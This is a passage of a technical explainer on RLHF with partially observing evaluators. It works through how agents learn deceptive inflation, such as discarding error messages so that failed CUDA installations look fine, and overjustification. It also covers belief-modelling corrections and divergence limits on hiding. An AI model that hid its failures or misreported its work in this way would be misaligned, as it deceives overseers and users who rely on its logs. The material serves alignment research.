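The proof needs only arithmetic. In any run, at least one of E⁺ and E⁻ is zero, and E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

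average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

Now take a policy π that looks better than a comparison policy π′ but does worse. Write the equation for both policies, subtract one from the other and rearrange:

(increase in overestimation) + (decrease in underestimation) = (J_obs(π) − J_obs(π′)) + (J(π′) − J(π))

Both brackets on the right are positive, so at least one term on the left must be positive. If overestimation has increased, π shows deceptive inflation, since we already know it looks better. If underestimation has decreased, π shows overjustification, since we already know it does worse.

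This argument does not require either policy to be optimal, so it also covers policies trained for a limited time or under a divergence limit. The theorem assumes optimality only to guarantee that one policy has the higher apparent return and the other has the higher true return. Suppose training maximizes J_obs − β × KL. The reference policy has a KL of zero, so the best policy under this objective must have an apparent return at least β × KL above that of the reference policy. If its true return is lower than the reference policy's, at least one of the two failures has still occurred, although the penalty can make them smaller.

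The earlier test case shows this. Training raised the apparent return by 0.12 and lowered the true return by 0.05. Average overestimation rose from 0.005 to 0.175, an increase of 0.17, which equals the apparent gain plus the true loss. There was no underestimation before or after training, so the change is purely deceptive inflation.

Li and colleagues restate the result as an inequality. Compared with the truly best policy, the policy that looks best must gain at least as much from evaluation error as it loses in true return. A large loss therefore requires a large difference in evaluation error between the two policies, so a search for large losses can focus on such differences.

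The reverse does not hold, since a policy can be overestimated and still be the best available. A policy can also be better than it looks and still be the wrong choice. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best option looks the same as a disastrous one, so evaluators heavily underestimate it. Training instead produces a mediocre option that evaluators also underestimate, though by less. The sign of a single policy's observation error is therefore little help in judging whether training has gone wrong, which requires comparing two policies.

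### Hiding a failed installation

To apply the theorem to the CUDA task, suppose that an installation succeeds half the time. The hiding cost is still 10, and the evaluator's suspicion is still 10%. Once the drivers are in place, the agent has three options.

| After installing the drivers | True return J | Apparent return J_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
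| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA and discard errors | −1.5 | 5.25 | 6.75 | 0 |

Normal logging is the best policy, with a true return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. The evaluator understands everything this policy produces, so its apparent return is also 3.5. Discarding errors lowers the true return to 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−14) = −1.5. But the evaluator values each silent log at −0.5, so the apparent return is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 5.25. Training on the evaluator's choices therefore selects discarding errors, which has an apparent return 1.75 higher than normal logging and a true return 5 lower. Overestimation rises by the sum, 6.75.

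How suspicious would the evaluator have to be to prevent this? The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure then looks like −4, while a silent log looks like 1 − suspicion × (5 + r). Hiding pays if the silent log looks better, which means

suspicion < 5 / (5 + r)

When r = 10, the switch occurs at one third. Above that, training selects normal logging, which is also the truly best policy. The success probability does not appear in the formula because it affects how often the agent has something to hide, but not whether hiding it benefits the agent.

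The threshold falls as the harm from hiding rises. If hiding does 1 unit of harm, the evaluator has to be 83% suspicious to deter it. If it does 95 units, a suspicion of 5% is enough, because even a small chance of such a bad outcome makes a silent log look terrible. Severe hidden failures are therefore easier to deter, but only if the evaluator thinks of them. An evaluator who never has is at zero suspicion and can't deter them, however severe they are.

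Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always solve the problem. If CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, but training will never select that policy as long as CUDA has any chance of installing. An attempt to install CUDA with its errors discarded leaves the same silent log as stopping if it fails, and a much better log if it succeeds, so it looks better than stopping at every level of suspicion.

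A very suspicious evaluator leads the agent to make a different mistake, called overjustification. If the success probability is 10%, the hiding cost is 1 and the suspicion is 90%, stopping has a true return of 1 but looks like −4.4, because the evaluator suspects that the missing log hides a failure. An attempt with normal logging has a true return of −2.5 and looks the same to the evaluator. A hidden attempt looks slightly worse, at −2.86. Training therefore selects the attempt with normal logging, and the agent gives up 3.5 of true return on an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing.

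### Paying to be believed

In Lang and colleagues' second example, the main problem is overjustification. The agent installs Python and then, if it chooses, NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation logs only errors, so a success leaves no trace. A `--verbose` option logs success as well, but the output is long and the user would rather not see it.

The agent's return is 0 if it stops after Python, 5 if it then installs NumPy successfully, and −1 if the NumPy installation fails. A successful installation with a verbose log returns 5 − r, where r is the penalty for the unwanted text. The evaluator sees nothing after Python if the agent stops there or if a default installation succeeds. The evaluator's trust is the probability that NumPy is installed, given that nothing appears after Python. In this example, the installation succeeds 90% of the time and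 r is 1.

| After installing Python | True return | Apparent return at 50% trust | Apparent return at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy with default logging | 4.4 | 2.15 | 3.95 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

At 50% trust, verbose logging looks best. It lowers the true return by 0.9, but the average underestimation falls from 2.25 to zero because the evaluator no longer has to guess. At 90% trust, stopping looks best because the evaluator assumes that NumPy is there, and the agent avoids the risk of a visible failure by not trying.

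That second policy shows both failures relative to default logging. Overestimation rises from zero to 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. The policy also meets the definition of overjustification, because it eliminates the small underestimation of successful default installations (0.45 on average) and lowers the true return by 4.4.

Training switches from one mistake to the other when stopping looks as good as verbose logging, which happens when 5 × trust = 3.5, or trust = 0.7. Default logging is truly the best policy, but it leaves no message when it succeeds, just as stopping does, and an error when it fails. Stopping therefore always looks better unless the installation never fails. This means ordinary training does not lead to the right policy at any level of trust, whereas in the CUDA task with a success probability of one half, a developer could in principle fix the problem by making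 evaluators more suspicious.

### The predictions in simulation

Lang and colleagues also ran both tasks as small simulations. A synthetic evaluator supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct runs. The researchers used logistic regression to fit a reward model with one value per state, then computed the optimal policy for the learned values. They held the success probability at 0.5 and varied the evaluator's belief and the penalty for hiding or for verbose text.

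In the CUDA task, the agent switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy task, the results matched the prediction except in four cases, where the agent chose verbose logging although the theory predicted it would stop.

The design of the reward model probably explains the difference. The proposition assumes that the learner can infer any return function over whole runs, but this reward model could only add up values of individual states. Such a sum can reproduce the apparent returns exactly in the CUDA task but not in the NumPy task. Trying NumPy without Python looks 1 worse than doing nothing, so a failure must be worth 1 less than a step in which nothing happens. After Python, the evaluator's trust adds value to silence, so the gap must be much larger, and the reward model had to compromise between the two.

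These simulations confirm the algebra and show that a standard learning procedure finds the predicted policies. They do not measure how suspicious real evaluators are or test whether people choose between logs as the formula describes.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorem combines a claim that training maximizes J_obs with an algebraic relation between J_obs and J. The relation is hard to avoid, but the claim about training depends on more assumptions, including that observations are deterministic.

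If the same run can produce different logs, for instance because the evaluator spot-checks a random sample of files, the labels reflect an average of choice probabilities, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. For example, one run's log might look like +6 in 30% of cases and −1 in the rest, while another run's log always looks like 0. The first run has the higher average apparent return, 1.1, but with k = 1 the evaluator prefers it only 49% of the time, so a learner given only the runs would rank it lower. Training would then no longer maximize J_obs exactly. The problem goes away if the reward model is given the same log as the evaluator, because each label then refers to a known observation.

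Lang and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann-rational choice is also unrealistic. They consider it an optimistic assumption and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. One of their examples supports this by showing that training can fail to favour the best option however the evaluator chooses between observations. An agent can aim for one of three outcomes, two of which look the same to the evaluator. Aiming for the better of these two is the best option, but it occasionally produces the third outcome, which looks different. If the evaluator's labels favour the shared appearance, the agent aims for the worse of the two lookalikes, because that produces the shared appearance every time. If the labels favour the third outcome, the agent aims for that.

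A belief over complete runs is another simplification. Nobody who reads a log assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of machine states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with features, which are general properties such as "the agent hid a failure". The true return adds up the value of each feature multiplied by the extent to which it is present. The apparent return uses the extent to which the evaluator believes it is present. Observation error then becomes

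Σ (believed strength − actual strength) × value of the feature

For a hidden failure in the CUDA task, the believed strength is 0.1, the actual strength is 1, and the value relative to stopping is −15. The error is (0.1 − 1) × (−15) = 13.5, as in the first table. The algebra of over- and underestimation is unchanged, and a developer has far fewer beliefs to ask about.

The feature model also shows that an evaluator can see the whole outcome and still misjudge it. For example, an evaluator may have the full text of a mathematical proof and be unable to tell whether it is correct. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

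*RLHS* (2025) argues that the same misalignment arises whenever evaluators are very uncertain about what has happened or what will happen next. A user who rates advice before acting on it has to predict the result, and an assistant can influence that prediction. The 2024 model can represent this if the run continues after the user rates the advice.

### When actions change what the evaluator sees

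In Lang and colleagues' formal model, observations depend on the state and not directly on the agent's actions, so the model seems to exclude an agent's closing message. For example, it leaves out a system that manages someone's savings and simply tells the owner that the savings are growing.

The restriction matters less than it appears to, because the state can include a record of the action. In the CUDA example, a failure with a visible error and a failure with a discarded error are already separate states, although the installation has failed in the same way. Li and colleagues, and Lang and Forré, let the observation depend on the full sequence of states and actions from the start. J_obs, J and the proof keep the same form. A misleading message is then another action that raises the apparent return.

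A more substantial alternative is to model the evaluator as a player in an assistance game, in which a human and an AI assistant both act and share the same reward function, but only the human knows it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) studies games in which both may see only part of the situation and the assistant's actions can directly affect what the human sees. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the human strictly more information. "Strictly more" means that someone with the fuller observation could reproduce the poorer one by adding noise or deleting details, but not the reverse. Discarding an error message fits this definition if it changes nothing else.

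In one version of the CUDA task, logging is off by default. The assistant can install CUDA silently or switch logging on first, and the installation succeeds half the time either way. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which yields 1 for both of them if CUDA works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment yields −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and both get 0. With a log, the human runs it only if the installation succeeded, and both get 0.5 on average. The best policy for the assistant is therefore to switch logging on, which also reveals its failures.

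The assistant's incentive in this game is the opposite of the agent's in RLHF. Here the human acts on the information, so a false impression leads to a bad decision, which lowers the payoff that the human and assistant share. In RLHF, the human only chooses between runs, and training rewards the agent for being chosen. Emmons and colleagues show more generally that if the assistant knows nothing that the human cannot see, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions.

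Even an assistant with the right goals may sometimes withhold information. Suppose a human is about to choose from a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. If the assistant cannot send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. This hides true information about availability but conveys more useful information about compatibility. The assistant would never need to do this if it had a free and reliable channel for messages, although Emmons and colleagues doubt that people and AI systems will always understand each other well enough for that.

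Human error is another reason. Suppose one of two command options is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better option, which is worth 4 on average. A Boltzmann-rational human with k = 1 earns about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. Under this model, the human makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value, and the manual shows that they are close in half the cases.

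These results describe ideal assistants, and finding optimal policies for such games is computationally intractable in general. They still imply that counting suppressed messages or shortened logs would not measure belief manipulation, because some omissions help the human. The definitions of deceptive inflation and overjustification avoid this problem by comparing apparent with true return, regardless of what the agent has shown or withheld.

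### An evaluator who knows the policy

One could argue that if the agent always discards its errors, a competent evaluator will soon learn that a log without errors is not evidence of success. Lang and colleagues prove a version of this claim. They show that J_obs = J if the evaluator knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons by Bayes' rule.

This is because the errors in a correct belief cancel when averaged over all the logs that the policy produces, even though the belief may be too high after one log and too low after another. In the CUDA task, an evaluator who knows that the agent always attempts the installation and hides every failure has a suspicion of 100%. The evaluator then estimates a return of −14 for a silent log and −1.5 for the policy, which is the policy's true return. Such an evaluator would not need a log, since they could calculate the average return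 from their knowledge of the policy and the environment.

Emmons and colleagues prove related results for assistance games. A human who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even if the assistant interferes with observations. If the policy changes between rounds, the human also needs to know the rule by which it changes. A calibrated prior over possible policies can replace exact knowledge.

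RLHF does not meet these conditions, because evaluators label runs before the final policy exists. In the earlier test case, 21% of the reference policy's runs leave a silent log, and one in 21 of those conceals a failure. An evaluator with perfect knowledge of the reference policy would therefore value silence at 0.476 and correctly estimate that policy's return at 0.70. After training, every silent log conceals a failure. The same evaluator would estimate the trained policy's return at 0.82, although its true return is 0.65, because the evaluator would still value silence at 0.476.

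To rank the two policies correctly, the evaluator would have to value the same silent log at 0.476 when it comes from the reference policy and at 0 when it comes from the trained one. A reward model that reads only the log can't do this, because it must give the log the same score in both cases.

Treating every silent log as a failure, in response to the hiding, would not help the evaluator either. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding errors, but it would also get 0 instead of the 0.5 it deserves when it stops early. Suppose the agent leaves all its errors visible. If it still stops early in 20% of runs, its true return is 0.70 and its apparent return is 0.60. If it attempts every installation, both are 0.65. Training would select the second policy, and the true return would fall as much as it did when the agent hid its failures.

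## What the evaluator's labels can settle once beliefs are modelled

Ordinary training treats every label as a judgement of what actually happened. A developer who knew what each log led the evaluator to believe could interpret the labels more carefully. In the NumPy task, for example, an evaluator with 50% trust values a silent log at 2.5. A developer who knows about the 50%, and knows that stopping after Python is worth 0, can infer that a successful installation is worth 5, because 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. Interpreting the labels this way would remove the observation error without showing the evaluator anything more.

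The learner cannot infer the 50% from the labels, because an evaluator with 25% trust who considers a successful installation worth 10 would also value the silent log at 2.5. Lang and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, and ask how much it could then learn about the true return from an unlimited number of labels.

### The belief matrix and the reward assumption

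One kind of information the learner has is the belief matrix B, which has a row for each log and a column for each run. Suppose that, for the part of the CUDA task after the drivers, the evaluator assigns a 10% probability to discarded errors whether the log shows nothing or shows a success.

| Log after the drivers | Success, normal logging | Success, errors discarded | Stopped early | Visible failure | Hidden failure |
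|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging the true returns from before (11, 11, 1, −4 and −14) with each row of B as weights gives the three apparent returns, 11, −0.5 and −4. The labels depend only on these three numbers, which cannot determine all five true returns. For example, if stopping were worth −1 and a hidden failure +4, the silent log's apparent return would still be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5. The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes to the true returns that leave every apparent return the same. It includes the change in this example, which lowers the value of stopping by 2 and raises that of a hidden failure by 18.

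The other is the assumption that returns are sums of fixed state rewards. A second matrix, Γ (gamma), counts how often each run visits each state. Here are four of its rows for the NumPy task, in which every run has four steps:

| Run | Start | Python installed | NumPy failed | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Try NumPy without Python | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Install Python, then stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
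| Install Python, then fail at NumPy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The image of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some choice of state rewards can produce. The top and bottom rows of this table add up to the same counts as the two middle rows, so for any return function in im Γ, the corresponding returns must also have equal sums. Any three of these returns therefore determine the fourth.

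Theorem 5.2 combines the two matrices. A return function G̃ fits all the labels exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in both ker B and im Γ

where G is the true return function and c is any constant. Lang and colleagues call the overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity.

The proof starts from the fact that the labels, as in ordinary training, fix the difference in apparent return between any two logs. If G̃ fits the labels, its apparent returns can differ from those of G only by a constant c. Each row of B sums to 1, so adding c to every return adds c to every apparent return. The difference G′ = G̃ − G − c has no effect on any apparent return, so it is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because both return functions are sums of state rewards. Conversely, adding such a G′ or a constant to G leaves every choice probability unchanged.

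If the ambiguity contains only zero, the labels determine the return function up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. Otherwise, no amount of data or learning algorithm can identify the true return function without further assumptions.

### NumPy: the labels are enough

In the NumPy task, the evaluator confuses only two runs, the one that stops after installing Python and the one that successfully installs NumPy with default logging. Every other run has its own log, so the labels determine its return relative to the others.

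The learner can then use the relation between the four rows. Trying NumPy without Python is worth 1 less than doing nothing, so a failure must be worth 1 less than an idle step. A failed installation after Python is worth −1, so stopping after Python must be worth 0. The learner can then find the value of a successful installation by dividing the value the evaluator gives the silent log by the level of trust, which gives 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 at 50% trust and 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 at 90%. The labels therefore contain enough information to find the right policy, although ordinary training fails at every level of trust.

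The result assumes that a failure is equally bad whenever it occurs. Suppose a failed NumPy installation did more damage once Python was installed, and was worth −3 instead of −1. At 50% trust, the same calculation would give a value of −2 for stopping and 7 for a successful installation, and these values would be consistent with every label.

### CUDA: two values stay open

In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same confirmation whether or not the agent has discarded error messages. The labels therefore fix only the average of the two returns, weighted by the evaluator's belief. The belief matrix gives normal logging a weight of 0.9 and discarded errors a weight of 0.1. Returns of 11 for both successes fit the labels, but so do returns of 9 with normal logging and 29 with errors discarded, since 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 29 = 11. The reward assumption allows the second pair because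 the two successes are separate states with separate rewards.

A learner that settled on 9 and 29 would choose the wrong policy, even with a perfectly accurate model of the evaluator. If half of all installations succeed, it would value normal logging at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2.5 and discarding errors at 0.5 × 29 + 0.5 × (−14) = 7.5, so it would discard errors. The true returns are 3.5 for normal logging and −1.5 for discarding errors.

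The labels may also fail to determine the value of a hidden failure. The calculation that solves the NumPy task starts from a run in which the agent does nothing and the evaluator knows it. In the CUDA task the evaluator can't know this from an empty log, because an agent that tries CUDA without drivers and hides the failure leaves one too. Lang and colleagues assume for simplicity that the evaluator gives a hidden failure the same probability when the log is empty as when it goes silent after the drivers are installed. If that probability is 10%, one can lower the value of doing nothing or stopping after the drivers by 2 and raise the value of every hidden failure by 18 without changing any label. To produce this change with state rewards, one can lower the reward of the starting state by 2, raise that of hidden failure by 20, and raise those of visible failure and both kinds of success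 by 2. A hidden failure after the drivers are installed would then be worth 4 instead of −14.

This second uncertainty would be resolved if the evaluator were more suspicious of one log than the other. Suppose the evaluator believes there is a 30% chance that an empty log hides a failure, and a 10% chance that silence after the drivers does. It then values the two logs at −4.5 and −0.5, a difference of 4. Visible failures show that the drivers account for 1 of this. The other 3 must come from the 20-point difference in suspicion, so hiding a failure must be 3 / 0.2 = 15 worse than stopping, which is correct. Lang and colleagues give a similar example in which two states look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time. The evaluator's belief about which state occurred then depends on the length of the wait, so the learner can work out the value of each state.

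Noise alone does not always cause ambiguity. Lang and colleagues consider two actions worth −1 and 2, and a signal that identifies the action correctly two times out of three. An evaluator who starts out thinking both actions equally likely values the two signals at 0 and 1. A learner who knows the error rate can recover the true difference of 3 between the actions. But if each run determines its log and two runs share a log, there are fewer logs than runs, so ker B must contain a nonzero element. The learner then needs assumptions about the return function to remove the ambiguity.

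An evaluator who never considers hidden failures is a more extreme case. In the earlier test case with four outcomes, the evaluator's suspicion is zero, so the value of a hidden failure does not affect any label, and any value between 0 and 1 fits. Depending on that value, training has changed the average true return by anything from −0.05 to +0.29, so the developer could not tell whether training helped, even with a perfect belief model. The developer could assume that a failure is worth the same whether or not the log shows it, but that assumption would come from knowledge of the task, not from the labels.

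### Training with a belief model

To use the theorem in training, Lang and colleagues add one step to ordinary reward learning. The learner adds up state values to get the return of each run, as usual, then averages the returns over the evaluator's beliefs and uses these averages to predict the labels. Training adjusts the state values until the predictions match the labels. The learner then optimizes the policy for the unaveraged returns. With unlimited data on every log, this method finds one of the return functions that Theorem 5.2 allows.

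Lang and colleagues compared RLHF that models the evaluator's beliefs with ordinary RLHF on four versions of the two installation tasks, with a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure or for verbose text. The learner with the belief model also received the synthetic evaluator's exact beliefs. Ten training runs of each version all led to the same policy. The table adds each policy's true return, calculated from the payoffs given earlier.

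| Task | Evaluator's belief | Ordinary RLHF | With belief model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success | 50% suspicion | Discard errors (3.0) | Discard errors (3.0) | Normal logging (3.5) |
| CUDA, 10% success | 90% suspicion | Normal logging (−2.5) | Stop (1.0) | Stop (1.0) |
| NumPy, 50% success | 90% trust | Stop (0) | Default logging (2.0) | Default logging (2.0) |
| NumPy, 50% success | 10% trust | Verbose logging (1.5) | Default logging (2.0) | Default logging (2.0) |

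The belief model led to the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the one failure to the ambiguity in the CUDA task. The second row has the same ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck. The theory therefore predicts only two of the three successes, both in the NumPy task.

A developer could not confirm these improvements by asking the evaluator, because correcting for an evaluator's beliefs during training does not change those beliefs. In the second row, which is the earlier example of overjustification, the evaluator would still rate normal logging above stopping.

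Modelling beliefs can also lead to a worse choice. Lang and colleagues describe a choice between three actions. Two look the same and are equally good, and the third is better. Suppose the values are 0, 0 and 1, and the evaluator thinks the two lookalikes are equally likely. Ordinary RLHF learns these values and picks the third action. A learner with the correct belief model might infer 2, −2 and 1, which fits the labels just as well, and pick the first action. Lang and colleagues leave open how a learner should choose among return functions that fit the labels, and how it could act cautiously when those functions disagree.

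### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

In practice, a developer would know the belief matrix only approximately. Theorem 5.4 shows that small errors in it lead to small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. Let ρ be an upper limit on the size of the error in the matrix, measured by how much the error can stretch a list of returns. Then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × X × Y × (12 × X × Y² + 1)

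where ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of squared returns. Y is the largest factor by which B can stretch a return function in im Γ, and X is one divided by the square of the smallest such factor. If B almost erases some difference between return functions, X is very large. The same limit applies to the error in the average return of any policy, so a policy that is optimal for the inferred returns falls short of the best policy by at most twice this amount.

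The theorem requires ρ to be below a threshold that depends on X and Y. It also assumes the learner knows the apparent returns exactly and picks the return function that comes closest to reproducing them. It does not cover the CUDA task, where some ambiguity would remain even if ρ were zero.

The bound is loose in the earlier example with the noisy signal. Suppose the developer thinks the signal is right 68% of the time, when it is actually right two thirds of the time. The inferred values are then −0.89 and 1.89 instead of −1 and 2, an error of 0.16, while the theorem only guarantees an error below 58. Lang and colleagues give a simpler bound for cases like this one, with as many observations as runs, and it limits the error to 1.07.

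A mistake about the evaluator's belief matters more when that belief carries less information about the outcome. In the NumPy task, the learner divides by the evaluator's trust to find the value of a successful installation, which is really 5. If trust is 90% and the developer assumes 80%, the learner infers a value of 5.6. If trust is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, it infers 2.5. In the second case, with a 50% chance of success, default logging appears worth 0.75 and verbose logging 1.5, so the learner wrongly prefers verbose logging, as ordinary RLHF does.

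### Features and covering models

In the feature model of Lang and Forré, the learner has to find one value per feature instead of one per state. The choice of features can remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose the features for the CUDA task are working drivers, working CUDA, a failed installation and a hidden failure. Both kinds of successful installation then have the same features, so they must have the same return, and the learner can no longer infer a bonus for discarding errors. But if the evaluator is equally suspicious of both silent logs, the labels still don't determine the value of a hidden failure.

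Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the apparent returns determine the true returns, and faithful if the true returns determine the apparent ones. The 2024 model is always faithful, because an apparent return is an average of true returns. A feature model can fail to be faithful if the evaluator believes that a run has a combination of features that no run could produce.

A developer is unlikely to know which features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré introduce a weaker requirement called covering. Each choice of feature values produces a pair of return functions, one true and one apparent. A substitute model covers the evaluator's actual belief model if it can produce every pair that the actual model can. The substitute may use quite different features. For example, it covers the actual model if each of the evaluator's features is a fixed weighted sum of the substitute's,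 with the same weights for what happened and for what the evaluator believes happened.

If the substitute is also complete, the developer can recover the true returns by fitting it to the labels. The substitute can produce the actual pair of true and apparent returns, and completeness means that only one true return function is consistent with the observed apparent returns. Adding features makes it easier for the substitute to cover the evaluator's model but harder for it to be complete, because the learner has more unknown values to find from the same labels.

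Lang and Forré propose building covering models from foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current chatbots. Such a network may already represent many of the concepts people care about. The developer would fit feature values to the labels using the network's representations of what someone who saw only what the evaluator saw would believe, then apply those values to its representations of what happened. For this to work, the network must represent the evaluator's mistakes as well as the facts. If it correctly represented an installation as having failed but wrongly represented the evaluator as aware of the failure, the developer would misinterpret the labels.

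Lang and Forré did not test this proposal, and they left to future work the theory of models that only approximately cover the evaluator's beliefs. The 2024 experiments did not involve a language model. Lang and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn deceptive behaviour when evaluators have a partial view or too little time, but that evidence does not test this way of correcting the problem.

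## How much belief manipulation a divergence limit allows

Even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, a developer may be unable to tell from the labels how bad a hidden failure is. A divergence limit does not depend on how severe the failure is. It restricts how often the trained policy can hide, meaning discard its error messages, whatever the evaluator thinks of the resulting log. How tight this restriction is depends on the base rate, which is the share of runs in which the reference policy hides.

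### From a divergence to a probability

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, guarantees that summarizing outcomes never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. One possible summary replaces each complete run with a yes or a no, depending on whether the agent hid. If the reference policy hides with probability b and the trained policy with probability p, then

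p · ln(p / b) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − b)) ≤ KL between complete runs

The left-hand side is the smallest KL at which a policy can hide with probability p. The inequality doesn't depend on the evaluator, so it holds even for behaviour that leaves no trace in the log. At a base rate of 1%, hiding half the time requires a KL of 1.6 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), and always hiding requires ln 100 = 4.6 nats. At a base rate of one in a million, the figures are 6.2 and 13.8 nats. The table gives the highest rate of hiding that each limit permits.

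| KL limit (nats) | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.01% | Base rate one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 36% | 16% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 26% |
| 5 | 100% | 62% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 76% |

In the earlier test case with four outcomes, training raised hidden failures from 1% to 35% of runs at a KL of 1.30. A KL limit of 1.30 permits at most 43%, so the inequality is informative in this case.

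A simpler formula follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality that also underlies Mroueh's bound. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it to limit a reward model's average error. If we count the error as 1 when the agent hides and 0 otherwise, the same inequality limits the rate of hiding:

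p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1 / b)

The KL divergence needed to make hiding universal depends only on the logarithm of its base rate. Hiding that starts in one run in a million therefore needs only three times as much divergence as hiding that starts in one run in a hundred. To keep a one-in-a-million behaviour below 1% of runs, a developer would have to hold KL divergence to about 0.08 nats.

### Limits that react more strongly to rare behaviour

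The corresponding inequality for chi-squared is

p ≤ b + √( χ² · b · (1 − b) )

In the test case, where the chi-squared divergence was 11.95, a chi-squared limit at that value permits hidden failures in up to 35.4% of runs, almost exactly the actual 35%. Its advantage over a KL limit grows as the behaviour gets rarer. Letting the policy always do something useful that the reference policy does 5% of the time requires a KL limit of 3.0 or a chi-squared limit of 19. That KL limit would also let a behaviour that occurs in one in a million of the reference policy's runs rise to 26% of runs, while the chi-squared limit would hold it to 0.44%.

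Total variation is worse than either, because a limit of 0.3 lets any behaviour become 30 percentage points more common, however rare it was. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that only the actions that maximize the score gain probability under such a limit, and those are the actions to worry about if the score is wrong.

One can also limit the ratio of new to old probability directly, as Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces it. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's options by score and picks at random from the top 10%. No option becomes more than ten times as likely, so a base rate of 1% can rise to at most 10%. The average of any measure of harm that is never negative can also rise at most tenfold, even if the score ignores that harm. The announcement's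 example is a market crash caused by an agent that only tries to make money on the stock market.

In the CUDA task with a 50% chance of success, hiding has a higher apparent return than normal logging (5.25 against 3.5) but a lower true return (−1.5 against 3.5). If the reference policy hides in 1% of runs and otherwise logs normally, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks these two options by apparent return hides in 10% of runs. This lowers the true return from the reference policy's 3.45 to 3.0.

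*Explained simply quantilizers* adds that no other kind of agent can give this guarantee for every possible true goal. It also warns that the harm can multiply over repeated choices. If an agent quantilizes each of five commands separately, some sequences of commands could become 100,000 times as likely.

Best-of-n sampling also limits the ratio, since no answer can become more than n times as likely. Suppose a scorer ranks every run with hiding above every run without it. At a base rate of 1%, the best of 100 runs will involve hiding 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), at a KL of at most 3.6 nats. At a base rate of one in a million, it will involve hiding only 0.01% of the time, although a KL limit of 3.6 nats would permit 31%. The KL figure alone is a poor guide to how much hiding a method can produce, because reinforcement learning can use almost its entire KL allowance on one rare behaviour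 and best-of-100 cannot.

### A KL penalty in the CUDA task

As we saw, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each option's reference probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). In the CUDA task, the agent chooses the command but not whether the installation succeeds, so the reward here is the command's average apparent return. Hiding has an advantage of 1.75, so training multiplies the odds of hiding by e^(1.75/β).

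| Penalty weight β | Rate of hiding | KL | Apparent return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.05 | 3.60 | 3.23 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.60 | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 3.94 | 5.11 | −1.09 |

The true return falls at every penalty weight, but it falls less when the penalty is stronger. A developer who chose β by comparing apparent returns would pick the weakest penalty and so get the worst policy.

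Most of the damage happens over a narrow range of the penalty weight β. The policy hides half the time when β equals the apparent advantage divided by ln((1 − b)/b), which is 0.38 here. If the base rate b were one in a million, this threshold would be 0.13. The policy would then hide in 0.1% of runs at β = 0.25, but in 98% of runs at β = 0.1.

### Divergences in real training runs

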